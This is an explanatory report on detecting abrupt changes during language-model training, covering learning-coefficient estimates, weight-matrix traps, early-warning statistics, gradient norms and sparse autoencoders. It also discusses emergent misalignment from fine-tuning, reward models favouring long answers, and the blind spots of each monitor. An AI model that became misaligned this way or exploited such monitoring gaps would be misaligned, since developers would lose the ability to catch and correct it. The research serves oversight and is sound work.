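With a single weight, volume is length. If the loss is w², then w² ≤ ε for every w between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval shrinks tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴, which is much flatter near its minimum. The LLC differs from ordinary curvature, because a loss of 100w² has a hundred times the curvature of w² but the same LLC.

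In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights, the LLC is d/2. A weight that can change freely without affecting the loss adds nothing to the LLC. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) therefore describe the LLC as an effective parameter count that accounts for such redundancy, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*.

The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It concerns Bayesian learning, in which probability is spread over all possible weights and each new example shifts it. After n examples, most of the probability lies near the solution with the lowest value of

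n · L + λ · log n

where L is the solution's loss. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but an LLC lower by 10. The two are level when n / log n = 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which happens at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples the simpler solution has more probability, and with more examples the accurate one does. Learning should therefore proceed in jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Real training adjusts a single set of weights step by step, and its exact relation to the Bayesian process remains an open problem, as Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, acknowledge.

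### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead start from a checkpoint and let the weights wander nearby. At each step, a program moves the weights slightly downhill on the loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. The estimate depends on how much higher the loss is, on average, along this walk:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

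Here n is a sample size and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk relative to the noise. If the pull towards the checkpoint is negligible, the formula gives the right answers for both examples. The average of w² under the sampling distribution is 1/(2nβ), which gives an estimate of 1/2, and the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

The pull, whose strength is written γ, can distort the result. For the loss w², the estimate with a pull is nβ / (2nβ + γ). If γ is twice nβ, the estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which is the correct value for w⁴. The estimate also depends on the step size, the number of steps and the batch size. In the middle of training, the checkpoint may not be at a minimum, and the estimate can be negative if the walk finds weights with a lower loss. Developers can therefore compare checkpoints only if they keep the sampling settings and the loss function fixed.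 They also cannot compare values between models with different architectures.

The sampling takes much more compute than an activation reading because every step needs a backward pass. At 6N operations per token, four walks of 500 steps, with 3,200 tokens per step, would take 38,400,000N operations. This is more than 3,000 times the 11,500N estimated earlier for a reading. It equals 2,000 steps of the small fine-tuning run, which lasts only about 120 steps, but only about six steps of the large run. An estimate every thousand steps of the large run would therefore be practical if such small batches were enough.

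### What the coefficient has matched

Hoogland and colleagues provided the main evidence that the LLC follows stages of development in transformers, the architecture of most language models. They trained small transformers on text and on artificial regression problems, and estimated the LLC during training. Barez and colleagues report that changes in the estimates coincided with known events in the models' development, including the formation of specialised attention heads.

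Wang and colleagues later estimated the LLC separately for each attention head in a two-layer transformer. Heads that developed similar functions had similar curves during training. Those with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, while those with low values followed simple rules such as copying a repeated pattern or matching brackets. Unlike a score designed for induction heads, this method doesn't require the researcher to say beforehand what kind of head to look for. But it takes a lot of compute and has been tried only on toy models.

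Carroll and colleagues studied the reverse of grokking, a transition where a model first finds a general method and then abandons it. Their transformer had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. Each input was a series of 16 pairs (x, y), where y was a weighted sum of the eight entries of x plus noise. The model had to infer the hidden weighting, called the task, from the pairs it had seen so far. The training tasks came from a fixed set. The model could memorise this set and work out which task applied, or it could use ridge regression, a statistical method that also handles new tasks.

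With between 16 and 128 tasks, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then specialised in the memorised tasks, so its error on new tasks fell and then rose. With 362 tasks or more, it reached ridge regression and stayed there. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where the transformer began to approach ridge regression before specialising. This agrees with the theory, in which a simpler solution comes first and a more accurate, more complex one replaces it.

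However, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC only in fully trained models. Their experiment supports an explanation of the detour, but it doesn't show that the LLC can be used to detect the switch as it happens. Two results also fit the theory poorly. The LLC unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, and models trained on many tasks did not leave ridge regression, although the theory implies that every model eventually should.

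The same study also includes a measurement that takes much less compute. The team recorded each checkpoint's outputs on 512 fixed sequences and calculated the main axes along which these outputs varied across all the runs. The second axis roughly separated the general solution from the memorising ones, although the calculation used no description of either. As few as 16 sequences gave similar results. The measurement needs only forward passes, but the team calculated the axes from a whole family of finished runs.

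Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it with a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the training episodes and in a random position in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers chose the moves. The grid allows only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate exactly the agent's regret, the gap between its average reward and the best possible one. Regret replaces the loss in the LLC. The table gives the estimates for 25 separately trained agents.

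| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, the LLC rose quickly while regret dropped. Elliott and colleagues had chosen training settings to maximize the number of runs that went through both transitions. Under some other settings, agents skipped the second phase. Regret, the ordinary performance measure, also showed the transitions clearly, so in this experiment the LLC confirmed them but revealed nothing new.

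It is unclear how far the result extends, because the proof requires that no sequence of moves ever earns more than the best average return from its starting position. This condition holds on a grid where every move has a predictable outcome, but it can fail when rewards depend on chance.

### Tests that need only the weights

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proposes a check for overfitting that uses only the network's weights, so it needs no prompts or training data. A network overfits when it adapts too closely to its training examples and performs worse on new inputs.

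For each weight matrix W, with R rows and C columns, a program shuffles all the entries at random. It then computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/R, which show how strongly the shuffled matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with variance σ², random matrix theory predicts that almost no eigenvalue will exceed

σ² · (1 + √(C/R))²

where C is the smaller dimension. For a matrix of 784 by 200, the limit is about 2.27σ². The program counts every eigenvalue that lies further above the limit than chance would explain, and Prakash and Martin call these outliers correlation traps.

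They tested the count on networks trained far past grokking, until accuracy on new examples fell again. The table shows the results for a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition.

| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Mean traps per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
| After grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Late decline | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

Training accuracy is the same in all three stages, and test accuracy is poor in the first and last, but traps appear only in the last. A three-layer image classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and a GPT-2-style transformer that had to combine pairs of artificial facts showed the same pattern. In the image classifier, weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, reduced both the number of traps and the late fall in accuracy.

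Shuffling preserves the values of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so any outlier that survives must come from the values themselves, such as a few very large ones. Two matrices with the same values in different positions would have the same expected number of traps, even if one carried out a useful computation and the other was scrambled. The test would therefore miss misalignment that rearranged the weights without producing such extreme values, because the expected count would not change.

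Prakash and Martin also sort traps into harmful and benign by replacing each trap with a random vector and measuring how much the network's outputs change on random inputs. But they count a trap as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction. In most cases, replacing a trap lowered accuracy further or had very little effect, so some "harmful" traps still contribute to the network's correct predictions.

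Counting traps takes little compute for a measurement of a whole model. With matrices about 4,096 wide, it takes very roughly 10,000 operations per weight, about the same as one activation reading. Prakash and Martin ran the count on OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and found many traps. They had no training history for the models and did not show that the traps did any harm. They suggest that regulators could use trap counts to help judge safety, but warn in their limitations section against using them as safety scores without tests of behaviour.

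*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the arrangement of the weights, which shuffling destroys. The method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and extracts the main directions of the difference in each matrix's output space. While the fine-tuned model is in use, the method tracks the normal range of similarity between activations and each direction, and flags an input if any token's similarity falls outside that range. Because it detects unusual inputs, it is a monitor for deployment rather than training.

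Developers could extract the same directions from the difference between two checkpoints. This would be easy with LoRA, because its two thin matrices already contain the whole change. Developers would still have to find out what each direction does. The total size of the change is a simpler signal, but it detected misalignment poorly in tests by Nghiem and colleagues.

### Dividing a run into states

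Hu and colleagues made an early attempt to find stages automatically. They reduced each checkpoint to 14 simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their variance and the spread of each matrix's singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. Using this kind of model means assuming that a run is always in one of a few hidden states, that each state has typical values of the statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. They fitted the model by searching for the states and transition probabilities that make the recorded sequences most likely.

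The researchers trained 40 networks on each task, changing only the random seed. On addition with remainders, the runs left the first state by different routes. Two went straight to the state in which the network generalises and learned the task in 1,810 epochs (passes through the training data) on average. Another 34 went through one intermediate state and took 2,950 epochs, while the other four took a longer route and needed 5,450. Hu and colleagues call an optional state associated with slow learning a detour. The overall size of the weights fell by a moderate amount on the fastest route, and by too little or too much on the slower ones.

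The share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in learning time on this task. A high figure is expected, because a run that learns late will have spent longer in the early states. Hu and colleagues say they were not forecasting.

A boundary between states is also weak evidence of a phase transition. When Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled photographs, learning was smooth and all 40 runs followed the same path. The hidden Markov model still divided that path into five states, because it splits even a gradual trend into segments if they describe the statistics well. The method also needs many complete runs, which Hu and colleagues accept may rule it out for very large models.

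### From a changed measurement to a change in safety

A developer can't tell from a change in one of these measurements alone whether the model has become more dangerous. In every gridworld run, the LLC drifted down during the third phase, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues say this happened because training found simpler ways to represent the same policy. An alarm triggered by any sustained change would have flagged an agent that was already doing what its designers wanted.

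The LLC also doesn't identify what an agent is trying to reach. If the grid were mirrored so that the cheese often appeared in the top-right corner, an agent trained there could have mirrored weights and exactly the same LLC as the original, but head for a different place. The researchers knew that the second phase was a preference for the corner because they could calculate every move. With a language model, they would have to learn this from behavioural evaluations or a closer study of the model's internals.

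An unchanged measurement isn't reassuring either. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, the agent learns to go to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Its regret on the training episodes can still be as low as possible, and an LLC that had levelled off would be equally consistent with the agent having learned to find the cheese. The LLC depends on the chosen loss, so it may not reflect a difference that appears only in situations the loss leaves out. For the same reason, the training loss doesn't reveal emergent misalignment.

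The theory offers one reason to connect complexity with safety. If the intended policy is complex and an unintended one is simple and nearly as well rewarded, training may stay at the unintended policy for a long time. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this could help explain agents that pursue the wrong goal and reward models that favour long answers over good ones. These explanations are analogies with Bayesian learning, and their experiment tests only the mouse case.

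The induction-head experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers identified a mechanism, measured the ability it supports, and changed when the mechanism formed to see whether the timing of the ability changed too. None of the studies of the LLC, correlation traps or hidden Markov states described here does this for a disposition such as deception or power-seeking in a language model.

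Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for the LLC to be largely retrospective, because researchers have detected transitions and matched them to known events only after training ended. According to their survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred. When a curve has several bends, researchers have many chances to find a match afterward, especially if the model's development also contains several events.

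## Can a signal warn before the change happens?

Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor had a median lead of zero steps, and researchers have matched the LLC to transitions only in hindsight. To step in before a model changes, a developer needs a measurement that moves earlier. The theory of tipping points gives some reason to expect one. According to *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), very different systems show similar statistical signs before many kinds of abrupt shift. The best-known sign is that a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

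### Critical slowing down

Suppose a single weight w has settled at w*, where the loss L has a minimum. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill at a rate proportional to the slope, so dw/dt = −L′(w). Near the minimum the slope is approximately a·(w − w*), where a is the curvature L″(w*). The displacement x = w − w* then follows

dx/dt = −a·x, which gives x(t) = x(0)·e^(−at)

A disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in the time τ = 1/a, called the relaxation time. If the minimum gradually flattens, a approaches zero and τ grows without limit. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

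Training also adds noise, because every batch pushes the weight in a slightly different direction. In discrete steps with learning rate η,

x(t+1) = (1 − ηa)·x(t) + noise

If the noise is independent at each step and has variance s², the variance of x settles at s² / (1 − (1 − ηa)²), and neighbouring values of x have a correlation of 1 − ηa. The table shows what happens as the minimum flattens.

| ηa | Steps to recover to 37% | Correlation between successive steps | Variance of x |
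|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 | 0.9 | 5.3s² |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 0.99 | 50s² |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | 0.999 | 500s² |

A developer can look for these effects without measuring the curvature, simply by following how much something fluctuates and how long each fluctuation lasts.

The derivation assumes that the minimum flattens slowly enough for the weight to keep settling into it, and that the noise stays constant. In training, the noise often changes. It comes from the batch gradients multiplied by the learning rate, so when ηa is small, the variance of x is roughly proportional to η/a. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the variance as halving the curvature. Many training runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later, so a monitor that doesn't account for the schedule could give a false warning of a transition while the learning rate is rising.

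Variance can also grow when no change is approaching. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on random batches, near a point where the average loss is level. The fluctuations reach a limit in sharply curved directions but keep spreading in nearly flat ones, where their variance grows roughly in proportion to time. The equation above gives the same result when a = 0. The variance after t steps is t·s², so it doubles between step 1,000 and step 2,000 even though the loss landscape has not changed.

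### Abrupt changes without a warning

A system can leave a minimum that hasn't flattened. In a second-order phase transition, the minimum flattens and the old state turns continuously into the new one. In a first-order transition, two minima coexist and the system jumps from one to the other. Both minima can stay steep until the jump, in which case recovery times and variances can't be used to predict it.

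Researchers disagree about which kind of transition grokking is. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that it is first-order. The network gets stuck in a metastable state, which withstands small disturbances even though a better state exists, until noise carries it over the barrier between them. The logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Taken literally, doubling the batch size squares the waiting time, turning 1,000 steps into a million. The evidence comes from a model simple enough to solve with equations, and the paper presents the effects of depth, batch size and learning rate as predictions for others to test on the usual grokking tasks.

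*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a different mechanism. In its setting, grokking happens near a critical point where the overfitting and general solutions exchange stability. Flat directions in the loss landscape keep training near an almost stable solution for a very long time, which the authors compare to critical slowing down. They conjecture that grokking elsewhere has the same cause, but they can't prove it. If each account is right about its own setting, a monitor based on fluctuations could work on one network and fail on another, even if both have the same accuracy curve.

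There is a theoretical reason to expect early warning to be difficult in deep networks. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the competition between prediction error and model complexity in the training loss leads to a second-order transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more than one. Language models have many layers, but the theorem covers only transitions with this cause, and a structure such as an induction head may form for other reasons.

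### The two-datapoint reduced density matrix

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) look for early warnings in the losses of individual examples. They compute a table of covariances between these losses, which they call the two-datapoint reduced density matrix, a name borrowed from quantum chemistry.

*Early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a blog post introducing the preprint, explains the idea behind it. A new capability affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to fluctuate together when training first explores a weight change that would help all of them. This could happen before the weights have moved far enough for the capability to work, and so before the average loss falls.

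The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose N reference examples and keep them fixed.
2. At regular intervals during training, compute the current model's loss on each example.
3. Keep the latest T sets of losses in a sliding window, and drop the oldest set whenever a new one arrives.
4. Compute the N-by-N covariance matrix. The entry for examples i and j is the average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄ᵢ)(ℓⱼ − ℓ̄ⱼ) over the window, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and ℓ̄ᵢ is its mean.
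5. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the matrix. Each one gives the strength of an independent pattern in which the losses vary together.

Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is their variance, and the participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that matter:

Spectral heat capacity = (1/N) · Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)²

Participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

A second version covers the first few steps of training, when the window is still empty, by sampling weights at random from a narrow distribution around the current ones.

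Suppose there are four reference examples and the loss on each has a variance of 1. If the losses are independent, the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four eigenvalues are 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If every pair of losses instead has a correlation of 0.8, the shared pattern, in which all four rise and fall together, has the eigenvalue 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and the other three eigenvalues are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The heat capacity rises to 1.92 and the participation ratio falls to 16/11.68, or about 1.37. The first two rows of the table show these cases, and the other rows show fluctuations with other causes.

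| Behaviour of the four losses | Eigenvalues | Heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Pairwise correlation of 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.37 |
| The same correlation, fluctuations twice as large | 13.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 30.72 | 1.37 |
| Independent, but one loss has a variance of 5 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.29 |
| All falling steadily in step | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |

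The matrix also shows which examples are involved. Each eigenvalue has an eigenvector, which gives each example a weight. A developer can read the examples with the largest weights to see what they have in common.

The method takes very little compute. With 100 examples of 50 tokens, a reading takes 10,000N operations, slightly fewer than the activation reading described earlier. Computing the covariances from a window of 20 readings adds only about 200,000 operations in total. Each reading produces 100 numbers to store. The program uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to text, so the method would work even without access to the activations or weights.

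Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. According to the blog post, it can also rise before one type of first-order transition, in which the weights first reach a narrow valley in the loss landscape and then move along it. They observed this in deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity between them. They also tested the method on grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, and according to the post it worked in almost every setting without tuning.

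Almost all of those settings involved known transitions. The team reproduced each transition, located it, and then checked where the heat capacity had spiked. Tests like this can show that a spike tends to accompany a transition, but not how often a spike occurs when no transition follows.

The proof is also hard to apply to emergent misalignment. Critical slowing down happens when a system has settled into a state that then slowly flattens. Fine-tuning on harmful data begins with a sudden change of dataset, and the loss starts falling immediately, so the model may never be close to a settled state. A spike before misalignment would still be useful, but it would need separate evidence.

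### False spikes and blind spots

The third row of the table shows the simplest problem with the heat capacity. When every loss fluctuates twice as much, the variances and covariances quadruple, and the heat capacity increases 16-fold even though the losses are no better coordinated. A higher learning rate could cause this. The participation ratio equals N / (1 + heat capacity/λ̄²), so the scale cancels out and the ratio stays the same. It contains the same information as the heat capacity, except for the overall size of the fluctuations. A developer could use the participation ratio to rule out changes of scale, but it would also miss the growth in variance that critical slowing down predicts.

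A single erratic example can also produce a high reading. In the fourth row, the losses are independent, yet the heat capacity is higher than in the case with strong correlations. Scaling each loss to unit variance would prevent this, but it would again hide real growth in the fluctuations.

The signal may also fail to distinguish a transition from ordinary learning. A reader of the blog post asked whether one eigenvalue would also dominate when a model learns a skill gradually. The last row suggests it would. If four losses fall linearly together, their correlation is perfect, the largest eigenvalue accounts for all the variance, and the participation ratio is 1. Subtracting each loss's trend within the window would remove this effect, but could also remove the start of a real transition.

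The window's length also affects these estimates. A covariance matrix from T readings has at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so with 100 examples and 20 readings, at least 81 of the 100 eigenvalues are zero, whatever the model is doing. If the losses are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, the true heat capacity is 0, but the expected estimate is about 5.3, and the participation ratio comes out near 16 instead of 100. Estimates from real readings are worse because successive checkpoints resemble each other. When recovery takes 100 steps, 20 readings ten steps apart cover only about two recovery times. A longer window gives steadier eigenvalues but responds later to a change.

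No choice of window helps if the reference examples don't involve the new behaviour. The blog post stresses this limit, which it says applies to every interpretable method of detecting transitions. With small artificial tasks, a modest random sample covers most of what a model can learn, but with a language model someone has to decide what to include. Tracking misalignment through losses is also difficult because a developer must write down a misaligned or aligned answer for the model to score, and the model may become misaligned in ways that hardly affect the probability of those words.

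### Gradient norms and abrupt misalignment

The gradient norm takes even less compute to monitor, because training already computes the gradient at every step. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, and its norm is the length of that list treated as a vector. A peak in the norm means that the loss on the current batch is unusually steep with respect to the weights.

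Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by producing it with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which changes a weight matrix using just two vectors. They reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour, with signs of it in the gradient norm and in the direction of the LoRA vectors. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and extended it to see whether these signs would recur.

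They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained the model on risky, then safe, then risky answers, for about 700 steps each time. They did this with a rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and they also tried the reverse order. To find sudden turns in the path of a LoRA vector v, they compared its position at step t with its positions five steps earlier and later:

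turn(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t)

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

The fine-tuned model became misaligned, but the internal signs were not reliable. The gradient norm peaked near step 200, a peak Rao and colleagues consider spurious, and again near steps 700 and 1,400, where the training data changed. It was also lower overall on safe answers than on risky ones. The LoRA vector turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment rate did not change with it, and the later phases had no such turn. In other phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

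This is a failed replication in a single model, and the comparison has weaknesses. Rao and colleagues judged the match between curves by eye and measured misalignment much less often than they recorded the vectors. According to the captions, they also compared a turn in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run, which used a different learning rate. The results don't rule out a precursor in the original experiment, but they suggest that a developer who sees a peak in the gradient norm should check for a change in the data before suspecting a change in the model's disposition.

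The same experiments show that an apparent transition can be an artifact of the training data. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Any signal that seemed to predict the lasting recovery would really have been predicting an effect of answer length.

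### Forecasts of grokking

Forecasts are easiest to test on grokking, because researchers can repeat it with little compute and use test accuracy to tell when it happens. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both lead times and false alarms, which few studies of internal signals do.

At every training step, their program records the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples. It summarises these 100 values by 19 quantiles, the levels below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the values lie. Over a window of training, it then fits a linear rule that predicts the next set of quantiles from the recent ones, and keeps only the main patterns of that rule. The residual measures how badly the simplified rule reproduces what happened:

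residual = size of the reconstruction error / size of the actual sequence

While the quantiles drift smoothly, a linear rule describes them well, so the residual is small. The residual grows when the distribution starts to change irregularly.

The team trained two-layer transformers on modular addition for up to 6,000 steps, varying the random seed and the strength of weight decay. They defined the onset of grokking as the step at which test accuracy passes 99%. With a weight decay of 1, onset came at step 3,398 on average. The main alarm went off when the residual exceeded ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. The table gives results for the seeds the team set aside for testing, which included 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

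| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught early | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

The main rule raised ten alarms, and only four of them preceded grokking. On an earlier set of seeds, the same rule caught none of the grokking runs. The AUROC for complete runs was much more favorable, at about 0.93, but someone watching a run has to choose one threshold in advance. The 95% interval for the median lead is also wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps.

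Simpler measurements are better for predicting which runs will grok. In another comparison, the total size of the weights had an AUROC of 0.98, while the highest residual in each run had an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. This is probably because weight decay affects both the size of the weights and whether a network groks. However, the residual does give some information about timing. When Wang and colleagues set the thresholds to give each signal a false positive rate of 50% on the earlier seeds, the residual detected 75% of the grokking runs in the test set, with a median lead of 273.5 steps, and the size of the weights detected none.

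Wang and colleagues also added the same amount of noise to the weights at different times. At the higher of two noise levels, the networks deviated about three times as much in windows with a high residual as in windows with a low one. A high residual thus marks a fragile period, as one would expect if the landscape were flattening, although the team doesn't claim to have found the cause. When the program halved the learning rate after each alarm, the networks did not reliably grok sooner than with fixed or random schedules, and one run in ten failed.

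How well the method works depends on which signal it uses. In a smaller comparison, log-probabilities triggered alarms in all four grokking runs, but two of the alarms came after onset. Hidden-state readings, with about 1,900 values, triggered none. Wang and colleagues attribute the missing alarms to the procedure, which was built for one-dimensional distributions, so the result is not evidence that activations contain no warning.

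*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports much earlier warnings from another signal, the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient updates depends on their order and is a sign of curvature. The paper includes 13 runs on SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Twelve of the runs grokked, and the defect rose first in 11 of those. At the fastest learning rate, the network grokked after about 1,700 steps, and the defect rose 47% of the way through them. At the slowest, grokking took about 115,000 steps, and the defect rose 2.6% of the way through.

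A lead that long is of limited use for forecasting. The defect rose at roughly step 800 in the fastest runs and step 3,000 in the slowest, a difference of about four times, while the time to grokking differed by almost 70 times. Somebody who saw the defect rise would know that the network might generalise later, but not whether to wait a thousand steps or a hundred thousand. The paper fits a formula to the leads:

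lead = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18

Using it as a forecast would require already knowing the time to grokking. It also gives impossible values within the range of the experiments. When grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps, the predicted lead is longer than the whole time to grokking, and at 115,000 steps it is about 140,000. Only one of the 13 runs did not grok, which is far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

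### Designing a prospective test

A prospective test would monitor each new run as a developer would, without knowing what comes next. Before the test runs begin, the team would use separate runs to set the reference examples, the interval between readings, the window length, the alarm threshold and the definition of onset. During each test run, the program would use only the readings taken so far, including for any baseline. It would record the earliest time an alarm could have sounded, which is the end of the second high window if the rule requires two.

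The definition of onset can make a signal's lead look longer than it is. If onset means 99% test accuracy, accuracy may already be climbing during part of the lead, when an ordinary accuracy curve would also have given warning. Also reporting the lead to an early threshold, such as the first clear rise above the starting level, would show how much of the lead came before accuracy began to climb. For misalignment, the people or models that grade the answers should not know when the signal raised an alarm.

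The test also needs runs without a transition. Some of these should learn gradually, and others should include a change of learning rate or a harmless change of data, because such events can move the same measurements. The number of these runs limits how precisely the test can estimate the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 12 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 runs with no false alarms.

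The proportion of alarms that are correct depends on how many runs have a transition. Wang and colleagues' main rule caught 80% of grokking runs and flagged 50% of the others. In their test set, where 5 of 17 runs grokked, 40% of the alarms were correct. If only one run in a hundred had a transition, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct at the same rates. A developer might accept this if an alarm only started an extra behavioural evaluation, but not if it stopped an expensive run.

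A signal should also beat simple alternatives, such as an alarm at a fixed step. For runs with a weight decay of 1, an alarm at step 2,330 would come about 1,068 steps before the average onset, which matches the median lead of the main rule without measuring anything inside the model. But it would raise a false alarm in every run that never grokked, so a fair comparison has to include both lead times and false alarms. Other alternatives are the loss, the size of the weights and random alarms at the same rate.

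A warning has to come early enough to act on, and reported results should include missed and late alarms as well as early ones. Early warning is especially hard in short fine-tuning runs. Wang and colleagues checked their method with segments of 250 to 1,000 steps, while the runs that Nghiem and colleagues monitored lasted about 120 steps. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 run where the last safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40, a 20-reading window would not have filled until step 20, even with a reading at every step.

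## How can monitoring find changes that nobody specified in advance?

The signals described so far depend on someone's guess about what might change. Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits before fine-tuning began, and the warnings based on per-example losses need reference examples that involve the new behaviour. Both can miss a change that nobody thought of. For example, early training checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or Spanish when the prompt was entirely in English, and none of the seven traits concerns the choice of language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigate this case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

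With open-ended methods, researchers first find what has changed inside the model and then try to name it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers think that a language model represents more concepts than there are entries in its activations, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate them again. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used this version:

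z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The matrix W_enc gives every feature a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results. The two b terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionaries in this study had 65,536 features and k was 100, so the network rebuilt each activation from about 0.15% of its dictionary. Under this limit, features tend to specialise in one concept, such as Python programming.

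The network learns without labels, so researchers have to name the features afterwards. They usually read the texts on which a feature is most active, or have a language model read them. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) gave a language model ten such texts and asked for a label. They then tested whether the model could use the label to distinguish five texts that activated the feature from five that did not.

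A program can pass the reference prompts through each checkpoint and record how often and how strongly each feature activates. People then need to name only the features that change. But some features will change by chance. If one in a thousand crosses the alarm threshold without any real shift, a dictionary of 65,536 features produces about 66 false alarms at every checkpoint.

### Reading a new checkpoint with an old dictionary

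A dictionary's directions may not suit a later checkpoint. Suppose that activations have two entries, k is 1, the offsets are zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the last of which stands for legal language. A feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. The table shows what happens if the model represents legal language just as strongly but in a new direction.

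| Activation on a legal text | Scores | Active feature | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4), original | 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0% |
| (2.4, 1.8), slightly rotated | 2.4, 1.8, 2.88 | (0.6, 0.8) | 8% |
| (−2.4, 1.8), at right angles to the original | −2.4, 1.8, 0 | (0, 1) | 64% |

In the last row, the model still represents legal language, but anyone using the old dictionary would see a different feature.

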